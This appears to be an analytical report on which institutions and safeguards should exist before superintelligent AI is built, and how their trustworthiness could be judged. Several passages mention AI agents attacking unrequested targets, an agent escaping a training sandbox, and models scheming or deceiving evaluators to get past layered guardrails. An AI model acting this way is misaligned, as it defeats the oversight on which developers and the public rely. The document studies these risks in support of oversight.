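# Preconditions for building superintelligent AI: institutional guardrails and the grounds for trusting them

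## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that substantially outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, are openly trying to. Many researchers, campaigners and politicians think nobody should build it until certain institutions exist and work, and some of those companies' leaders now agree with at least part of this view. Proposed preconditions include company commitments, national laws, outside inspectors, treaties, limits on whoever ends up in charge, and public consent.

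That position raises the question of which institutions are necessary, and the harder question of how anyone could tell in advance that an institution will still work when a company or government has a great deal to gain from evading it.

### Superintelligence, and how near it is

The definition above closely follows the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree the work is safe and the public strongly backs it. Each "all" in the definition rules out some systems. A system that beats the average lawyer, programmer and chemist does not qualify, because it must beat the best of them. Nor does a system that proves theorems beyond any mathematician but cannot negotiate a contract. *Hyper intelligence*, from the engineering association IEEE, also distinguishes superiority in "virtually all"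 domains from superiority in a limited set, and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 analysis with formalising many of the arguments about such thresholds.

In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second meaning. At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order takes its definition from the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. This report uses "superintelligence" only in the technical sense.

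Developers think the technical kind is close. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also expects superintelligence soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the main reason in September. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes this loop as only starting. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasts have changed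 quickly. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, still spoke of a serious chance "within the coming decade". The executives have products to sell, and Altman concedes that nobody has a strong intuition about what much smarter models could do or how quickly. But the executives are also asking for limits on their own work, which makes it less likely that their forecasts are only marketing. A forecast of one to five years matters even if it is uncertain, because a new regulator can easily spend that long hiring staff and writing its first rules.

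### Safeguards inside the model, guardrails outside it

A safeguard is a protection built into the AI system, such as training that teaches a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, or a filter that catches such requests before the model answers. A guardrail is an institutional rule or body that limits what developers, users or governments may do with AI. Examples are a law that forbids a company from releasing a model until independent testers have tried to break its filters, and the agency that employs those testers.

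The technical and institutional preconditions depend on each other. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. Careful training is a technical matter, but requiring developers to hold a model back takes an institution outside the company.

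Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, think institutional preparation for AI has fallen far behind technical work. Engineers have detailed plans for making AI more capible and for aligning it, which means getting its goals to fit human values. They see only vague plans for the courts, agencies and civic bodies that will have to absorb these systems. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a society unready for it. The criticism comes partly from within the industry, since two of the three work at Microsoft Research.

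### Before or after

A precondition is something that must be in place before development may go ahead. In most countries, for example, a medicine must succeed in a trial before it can be sold. By contrast, millions of people were driving cars long before any government made them wear seat belts.

Rules added after an AI system is built can still have an effect. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and Weyl and colleagues recount that within hours the company had switched the models off for every customer. But such an order applies only to a system that already exists, and it works only while the company can still switch the system off.

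Advocates of preconditions have few historical examples to copy. Weyl and colleagues collect cases in which societies adapted well to upheaval, but in several of the best known, the reforms came after the damage. The United States established antitrust enforcement and independent regulators after industrial trusts had become powerful. The Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, met in 1944, after one world war and a depression and during a second world war. Learning from disaster is tolerable if people are still able to learn afterward, but those who want preconditions for superintelligence doubt that they would be.

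OpenAI made that argument early, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They argued that "we can't just be reactive" about a technology that might threaten humanity's existence, and compared it to nuclear energy and synthetic biology. They mainly proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. It would cover any project above a set level of capability or of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to hold it. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could follow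 before any treaty existed.

The three also suggested that leading developers might agree to cap how much capability could grow each year. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They wrote that people around the world should decide the bounds for AI systems democratically, but acknowledged that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

There is a reasonable case against acting too early, but it applies to only some guardrails. Amodei, looking back at the 2023 calls for a pause, asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Similarly, an inspector in 2023 would have had only a rough idea of what to look for. But legal powers, trained staff, secure premises and working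 relations between governments take years to build and depend much less on the details of any one model.

### Loss of control, misuse and abuse of power

In this report, responsible use means building and using AI without losing control of it, letting others misuse it for mass harm, or letting those who hold it seize unaccountable power. The definition is limited to these three risks because any of them could do enormous, irreversible damage. There are other concerns. Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the main risks, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the moral status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

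Loss of control happens when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not choose, and they cannot stop it. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could cause catastrophic damage. Rules about selling models come too late to prevent this, because an agent can escape during training. One at OpenAI did escape from a training sandbox, a sealed computing environment. The relevant institutions are therefore those that can oversee a company's work while it is under way: outside evaluators with continuing access, and a regulator that can order a halt.

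Outsiders can misuse a model even when it does what its users ask. Someone with a grudge and little training asks a model how to make a pathogen spread more easily, or how to break into a hospital's network, and the model helps. The developer gains nothing from such a crime, but it saves money and time by testing less thoroughly, and most of the harm falls on strangers. Economists would see this as a problem like pollution, and the remedies are similar: legal duties to test before release, liability for harm, and security standards that stop thieves from copying the model and removing its safeguards. Since a careless developer in one country can endanger people in all the others, national laws will eventually need an international agreement to support them.

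MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a risk alongside takeover by AI itself. Past rulers needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom could refuse an order. A president or chief executive with enough capable AI might need far fewer of them. A milder version of the problem already exists in India's Aadhaar, a biometric identity system covering more than 1.3 billion people. It helped bring banking to hundreds of millions of people who had none. But as Weyl and colleagues point out, it is also surveillance infrastructure, and how dangerous it is depends on how democratic the government running it remains. Long-established institutions address this kind of abuse: courts, elections, legislatures with real powers of inquiry, and arrangements that keep any one person from holding all the controls. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence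 of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems are mature enough for the power that is coming.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If engineers learned to make a superintelligence perfectly obedient, they would largely remove the danger of losing control of it but increase the danger that its owner would misuse it. A world authority strong enough to find every secret training run would also be dangerous if the wrong people took control of it. OpenAI's founders acknowledged a version of this problem in 2023, when they argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

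### Trust and trustworthiness

A survey of public trust can rank a less trustworthy inspector above a more trustworthy one. Suppose one town's food inspector announces each visit in advance, gives nearly every restaurant top marks, and owes the job to a mayor who owns two of them. Residents see the certificates in the windows and trust the inspector. In the next town, the inspector arrives unannounced, swabs the chopping boards, shuts popular kitchens and publishes every failure. Residents there read about mouse droppings once a month and conclude that inspection is a sham.

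The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude that people take towards others, from trustworthiness, a property of those others. A person can have good evidence for trusting someone who does not deserve it. The residents of the first town may be in that position, since they have only the certificates to go on.

Most accounts of trustworthiness agree that it requires both competence and willingness to do what one is trusted to do, which is usually something specific. The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. For example, a public might sensibly trust an agency to test AI models for biological risks but not to decide who may use those models.

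The disagreement is about motive. For the moral philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust*, trusting people means believing in their goodwill as well as their competence, and on that basis giving them discretion over things one cares about. In *Trust and Antitrust*, she uses her own stamp collection to illustrate that nobody can guard everything they value, so people have to leave some of it in others' care. Her first attempt at defining trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", which she later restated in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997). She also distinguished trust from mere reliance, since a friend's broken promise is a betrayal, while a broken alarm clock is only a disappointment.

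Hardin's account of trustworthiness is less demanding and does not require kindness. He held that people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue and therefore count the other party's interests among their own. Critics reply that people with this motive may protect only the interests the other party can see. This objection is serious for institutions. A testing firm that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a strong reason to keep them satisfied, but it has a much weaker relationship with the public, who never hire it.

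Some philosophers, including Onora O'Neill, deny that trust requires goodwill, since people seem to trust strangers without assuming any. That view is helpful when the subject is an agency or a company, which has no feelings. Most of the philosophical work on trust concerns individuals and needs some adapting to apply to institutions. An institution's "motive" has to mean the aims of the people who work there and whatever shapes their conduct, such as who pays them, who appoints them and what earns a promotion.

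According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past a certain point, the more one person monitors and restricts another, the less the first can be said to trust the second. A public that checks every training run relies on the developer without trusting it in Baier's sense. For a technology this dangerous, much of the purpose of a guardrail is to make that possible. But the public still has to trust whoever does the checking, and the same doubts apply to them.

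Competence, willingness and vulnerability lead to three questions about any proposed institution: whether it can do the job, whether it wants to, and what happens to it if it fails. Baier's truster accepts being in someone else's power, but a public facing irreversible harm has good reason to want something firmer than acceptance. The cheerful inspector might be able to do the job but doesn't want to, and has nothing to fear from failing as long as the mayor stays in office.

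Good motives do not settle the third question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to suppose that Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 came from genuine concern, but still asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was, by Karpf's account, winning the race it wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sincere people can leave the company, lose an argument with their investors, or change their minds under pressure from a rival.

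OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), has the same gap. In it, Altman and Brockman ask developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman did propose an inspector in 2023.

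## What would count as evidence that a guardrail can be trusted

Even if Altman and Brockman's latest proposal had named an inspector, the public would still need a reason to believe that the inspector would notice a violation and report it. That reason could come from the inspector's record, what it has given up to do the job properly, tests, a written argument that critics have tried to refute, or other bodies that would catch what it missed. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have worked on the same problem for decades, and much of what they have learned is discouraging.

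### What a clean record can prove

If a new agency oversees AI for ten years and nothing terrible happens, we can judge how reassuring that record is with a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. When there are no failures in n independent trials, the chance of failure in any one trial is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run becomes more surprising as p grows, so the upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

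(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. After 1,500 patients without a case, they can rule out a rate above 1 in 500, but the drug may still harm 1 patient in 1,000.

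A guardrail against irreversible catastrophe has to do much better than that. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year may sound like an extravagant demand, but it still adds up to a 1% chance of failure per century. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000, so the record would have to cover 30,000 institution-years without a failure. Fifty national regulators would need 600 years to accumulate it. Civil nuclear power has run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, and those years include Chernobyl and Fukushima. The imaginary agency's ten clean years rule out only failure rates above 26% a year. (The shortcut is crude for small numbers. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

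Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about computer programs by a different route. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. Ten years without a failure therefore give even odds of ten more. Airliners need far better odds. One common requirement allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that may fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Testing a single copy would take more than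 a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

Most people start with some opinion, and a well-designed regulator deserves some trust before it is tested. But Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that initial trust. A thousand hours of testing can justify concluding that a program will probably run for a million only if someone roughly believed that before the test began. Rare faults are part of the reason. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

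Institution-years are worse evidence than machine-hours because they aren't independent. Regulators copy each other's rules, recruit from the same firms and live through the same booms, so a thousand pooled institution-years may contain only a handful of separate trials. Before 2008, financial supervisors in many countries could each point to a run of quiet years, and then many of them failed in the same crisis.

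A bad record is much more informative than a good one. An institution with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in its first decade. If an institution that claims this rate fails in that time, people should stop believing the claim.

### Promises that are expensive to keep

A track record is mostly evidence of competence. Evidence of motive comes from what people do when their duty conflicts with their interests, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. After we see how a developer acted, the odds that it is committed to safety are the prior odds multiplied by the probability that a committed developer would act that way, divided by the probability that an uncommitted one would.

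Suppose the company is initially as likely to be committed as not. It has promised to publish a safety report with every model, and it does. A committed company would keep that promise 95% of the time, but an uncommitted one would keep it 90% of the time, because reports cost little to produce and make good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability that the company is committed rises from 50% to about 51%.

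Suppose the company has also promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test. A model fails a few weeks before a rival's launch, and the company holds it back. A committed company might do that 80% of the time and an uncommitted one 10%. That ratio of 8 raises the probability that the company is committed from 50% to about 89%. It would take roughly 39 kept promises of the easy kind to have the same effect, even if each counted as independent evidence. Breaking a single easy promise, however, lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, because a committed company does so 5% of the time and an uncommitted one 10%.

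These probabilities are invented, and in real cases people will argue about them. Most of the argument should be about how an uncommitted company would behave. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described four kinds of "costly signal" for AI in 2023:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** go out at the start whatever happens later, as when a government builds a testing facility.
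- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, for example through years of continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs** also come up front, but good conduct can recover them.

Spending a lot of money does not by itself make a signal convincing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that sunk costs are a poor way for the United States to convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state would pay those costs too, because it has even more to gain than a restrained state from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack. The same problem arises with a company that hopes to build superintelligence first. If a reputation for caution helps it win government contracts in the meantime, an uncommitted company might hold back the failed model 60% of the time instead of 10%. Holding the model back would then raise an observer's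 belief that the company is committed from 50% to only 57%. Karpf has similar doubts about Amodei's call for a slower pace.

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. A government could place assets in escrow that it would recover only if it kept its word. This reduces what the government would gain by cheating, so the arrangement doesn't depend on anyone reading its intentions correctly. But the assets would have to be worth more to the government than control of superintelligence, and nobody knows how to put a value on that.

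### Making the institution fail on purpose

Many guardrails are idle most of the time. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish systems that run continuously from safety systems that act only in an emergency, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For a shutdown system, the useful figure is the probability of failure on demand. A regulator's power to halt a training run is similar. If no dangerous run has happened in ten years, that power has not been tested in that time.

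There has been at least one real demand, the US government's 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. That is one success in one trial. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior opinion, puts the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or two in three here. Five successes in five trials would raise it to six in seven.

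Drills can supply more trials without waiting for emergencies. A government could order an unannounced halt to a harmless training run and time the response. Testers could plant a false figure in a safety report, or offer an inspector a well-paid job in return for a lenient finding. They could also hide a cluster of chips from treaty inspectors to measure the chance of detection, or re-check auditors' work without warning. Thirty drills without a failure would suggest that the failure rate is below about 10%, and 300 would suggest that it is below about 1%.

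Butler and Finelli calculated how much this sort of acceleration can shorten testing. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing. A system that handled one input a month would need only 16 days if each test still took a tenth of a second. Institutions rarely face emergencies, which helps, but drills are slow. At one a day, 300 drills take less than a year, but the 30,000 needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 take 82 years. Drills can therefore expose a poor institution quickly and provide decent evidence that an institution is moderately reliable, but they can't show that it is reliable enough when a failure could end the world.

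Tests must also resemble real conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Officials who know that a drill is coming will make sure they are available. People who design planted violations can use only tricks they have thought of. Pressure is the hardest condition to imitate. A tester can pretend to be a dishonest engineer, but cannot easily reproduce a phone call from a president whose re-election depends on the company under investigation. Real cases in which an institution ruled against a powerful ally are better evidence that it can withstand such pressure than any number of exercises.

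When a drill exposes a weakness, the institution should fix it, but its earlier record then no longer fully applies, so the reorganised institution needs new drills. Likewise, a faulty repair to a program can introduce a worse fault, and people gain confidence in the repair only by watching the program run for a long time.

A guardrail that keeps passing tests also tempts people to stop checking it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and AI developers who adapt to one another over many rounds, and treats trust as a decision to monitor less. In the model, safe development lasts when monitoring is cheap and sanctions are credible. If compliance costs a developer more than the penalty it expects for cheating, unsafe development becomes attractive even if users check at first.

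### Safety cases

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system explain step by step why it is safe enough to use for a particular purpose and in a particular setting, and give evidence for each step. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it later spread to fields including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are published documents that state which dangers the companies test for and how they will respond.

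A safety case is an argument that divides one main claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for evidence to support. It must also include the reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Most safety cases concern machines, but the method suits institutions too. For example, the claim that a regulator can stop a dangerous training run within a day requires four things: the regulator finds out about the run, the law lets it intervene, its officials are willing to use that power, and the company obeys or somebody can force it to. The evidence for these might be, in order, inspectors' access, a statute, past orders against well-connected firms, and drills. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would break one of the steps, such as the president's power to dismiss the head of the agency without giving a reason.

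Setting out the argument this way makes it harder to hide a weak step behind plentiful evidence for a strong one. It also shows how doubts accumulate. If each of the four steps independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole argument has only about an 81% chance of holding.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability weakens as capabilities improve. The others depend more on people, who have to maintain the controls or decide which advisers are credible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) envisages someone such as an outside auditor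 reviewing a safety case before a company's board or a regulator relies on it.

The oldest complaint about safety cases is that people assigned to argue that something is safe will find reasons to think so. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) traces this charge of confirmation bias to a 2011 paper by Leveson. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and blamed a "culture of paper safety".

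Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including Britain's defence ministry have already considered and rejected risk cases. But they note that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, so the rejection leaves open whether risk cases are useful as a supplement, in the way that courts have found it useful to hear from both sides.

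Another problem is when the safety case gets written. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins had earlier rejected some criticisms of safety cases for wrongly assuming that engineers write them only at the end of development. Yet when Habli and his co-authors turned to frontier AI, they found that most of the literature does treat a safety case as something to write once the model exists. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not only because they passed flight tests. For an institution, the equivalent mistake would be to set up an agency, watch it for a year and only then write down why it works.

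The people relying on a good safety case may also not fully understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have made it weaker evidence of understanding. They propose that the decision-maker write a separate statement claiming to understand the decision and its framing, the system in its setting, and the argument for its safety. The statement would also list what the decision-maker does not understand, and whether that matters. Examiners could then test whether that person can explain the material, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional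 robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

AI adds a difficulty that bridges don't have, because people, and perhaps the AI system itself, may be trying to defeat the argument. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that any company could secure its models against the most capable states within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity. He also expected that it would be hard to rule out scheming, in which a model behaves well until it can safely do otherwise, using known methods. If he is right, developers writing an honest safety case for a very capable model would often have to admit that they had not established its main claim. That admission would be useful, provided somebody had the power to act on it.

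### Layers that fail together

Several guardrails together might meet the required standard even if no single one can. Suppose an outside evaluator misses 10% of dangerous models, and so does a government regulator. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same model only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Three such guardrails would all miss one dangerous model in 1,000, and four would all miss one in 10,000.

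Two guardrails that each miss 10% of dangerous models will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. But suppose a fifth of each guardrail's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a false report from the developer that both rely on. The shared cause then accounts for 2% of cases. Each guardrail also fails for its own reasons in another 8%, and those failures coincide 0.64% of the time (0.08 × 0.08), so together the guardrails miss about 2.6% of dangerous models. Adding a third guardrail that relies on the same report lowers the figure only to about 2.05%, and adding more like it cannot bring it below 2%.

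Software engineers once hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

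This could happen without the teams copying from one another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are simply harder, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The same can happen with unconnected institutions. Suppose nine models in ten are straightforward to assess, and two guardrails each miss 5% of the dangerous ones among them. The remaining models are deceptive, and each guardrail misses 55% of the dangerous ones. Each guardrail then misses 10% of dangerous models overall, but 3.25% get past both, and among the deceptive models 30% do. Deceptive models are presumably the ones that matter most.

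Testing can disprove independence but can't establish it at the low failure rates that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each software version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. It makes more sense to look for shared causes directly, by asking whether the evaluator and the regulator see different data, have different funders and answer to different people. Increasingly, investigators should also ask whether both use the same AI model to do their reading.

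### Whether a record carries over to stronger AI

All the evidence so far comes from institutions dealing with today's AI or something weaker, and people want to use it to predict how those institutions would handle superintelligence. A record supports a prediction about a new case only if the new case is very similar to the old ones. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity. For instance, they could not say how much weight to give experience with an automatic landing system when judging a system that controls the whole flight.

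Patell and Guest give two reasons why motives may not carry over either. A *power shift* changes the stakes. A fine or a scandal that deters a government today may seem trivial once AI has made that government much richer and stronger. In a *type shift*, elections and resignations replace the people in charge, or power changes what they want. Even if a company has turned down a billion dollars on principle, that doesn't show what it would do if offered control of the world.

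Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues more broadly that political theory has always assumed that governors and governed have roughly similar minds, and that nobody noticed the assumption because it was always true. He imagines a well-meaning superintelligence with legal authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost tries out six dimensions on existing institutions before judging the superintelligence on them.

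| Dimension | Question | Existing example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept its reasons? | A secret sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
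| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power over them? | The European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure; better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; better design may help |

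Four of the six failures are structural, meaning they come from the gap in ability and would persist however anyone built the arrangement. Citizens could not assess reasons beyond human comprehension. Even a kind superintelligence would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Legislatures would keep handing it more work because it performed better. A single authority would also be a single point of failure, though Rost thinks several competing systems might ease that problem.

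His most original point is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail at once if a superintelligence's overseers couldn't judge what it was doing. With a central bank, one check makes up for another. The bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can hire their own economists and replace the governor.

Rost anticipates the objection that his test is unfair because it judges a superhuman authority by democratic theories that require people to understand their rulers. He replies that the test does not condemn everything, since it gave mixed results for existing institutions. That reply is weak, because humans run all of those institutions. The argument is also more directly circular. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for governance to work, so governance fails across a radical gap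 by definition. This leaves open whether the gap between a given AI system and its overseers would be radical.

An institution that governs the people building a superintelligence differs from a superintelligence that governs people. A regulator halting a training run deals with executives, whose motives and excuses are familiar, and can have the power cut off without understanding the model. People can also often check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, anyone can see whether a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut one. This helps with narrow questions that have clear answers, but much less with judging whether a system that has passed every test is waiting for a better moment to misbehave.

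Rost's point about shared dependence does apply there. An evaluator, a regulator, a company's board and a court may have separate budgets and loyalties, but all four depend on someone correctly judging what a model can do and is inclined to do. If the model can fool whoever makes that judgement, they fail together. In the two-guardrail example, the shared part of their failures would grow from a fifth towards the whole, and their joint failure rate would climb from 2.6% towards 10%. It could go higher, because there is no reason to expect each guardrail's own failure rate to stay at 10% against a cleverer opponent.

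Some parts of a guardrail's record will stay valid longer than others. Evidence that a court will enforce a shutdown order against a rich company should hold up reasonably well from one generation of AI to the next, at least until AI changes who has power over the court. Evidence that an evaluator can spot a deceptive model may no longer hold once the next model is released. Aircraft engineers handle a similar problem by changing as little as possible between trusted designs. For AI, that would mean increasing capability in small steps, repeating the drills after each step, and using the newest model to help plan the staged violations.

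## Conditions proposed for allowing superintelligence to be built

Even if a developer produced a convincing safety case for a superintelligent system, somebody would still need to judge it and have the power to stop the project if the case wasn't good enough. Several groups have proposed rules for this, but they disagree about who should decide, how sure the decision-maker should be, and what the developer may do in the meantime.

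### Who has to prove what

Most laws let people act until someone shows that they are causing harm. A company can open a factory, and an official who wants to close it has to collect evidence and perhaps persuade a court. A precondition puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its project is safe enough before it begins.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose nobody can tell whether a planned training run has a 1% or a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. An ordinary law would let the run go ahead because the regulator can't prove it is dangerous, while a precondition would block it because the developer can't prove it is safe. Evidence about rare disasters is nearly always poor, so the burden of proof will decide many cases.

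Whoever writes the rule also has to choose what triggers it. Nobody knows beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a ban has to be based on something inspectors can measure, such as the compute a run uses, and will therefore stop some harmless projects. The rule's writers must also decide whether a project may go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond. US merger law lets companies complete a large deal if the authorities let the waiting period run out, but a drug company can't sell its drug until the regulator approves it.

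### Proposals, from a ban to a speed limit

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but Russell seems to mean that developers could end the prohibition by meeting a reasonable safety requirement.

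The statement is one sentence long and names nobody to judge whether developers have met the conditions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, collected the early arguments about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Max Tegmark, who was president of the Future of Life Institute when it released the statement, compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters didn't first define "child" or "labour". The policy analyst Dean Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right about how campaigns start, but Ball's point matters once someone has to write the law, because a factory inspector can check a worker's age but has no comparable way to identify a superintelligence.

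The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty with more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that governments might lift the ban when:

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve;
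- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious development project exists under global monitoring.

Governments could add further conditions, such as a way to deal with mass unemployment. The treaty would have no end date. A council, at first only the United States and China, could amend it by consensus, so either country alone could keep the ban in place. The ban would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many.

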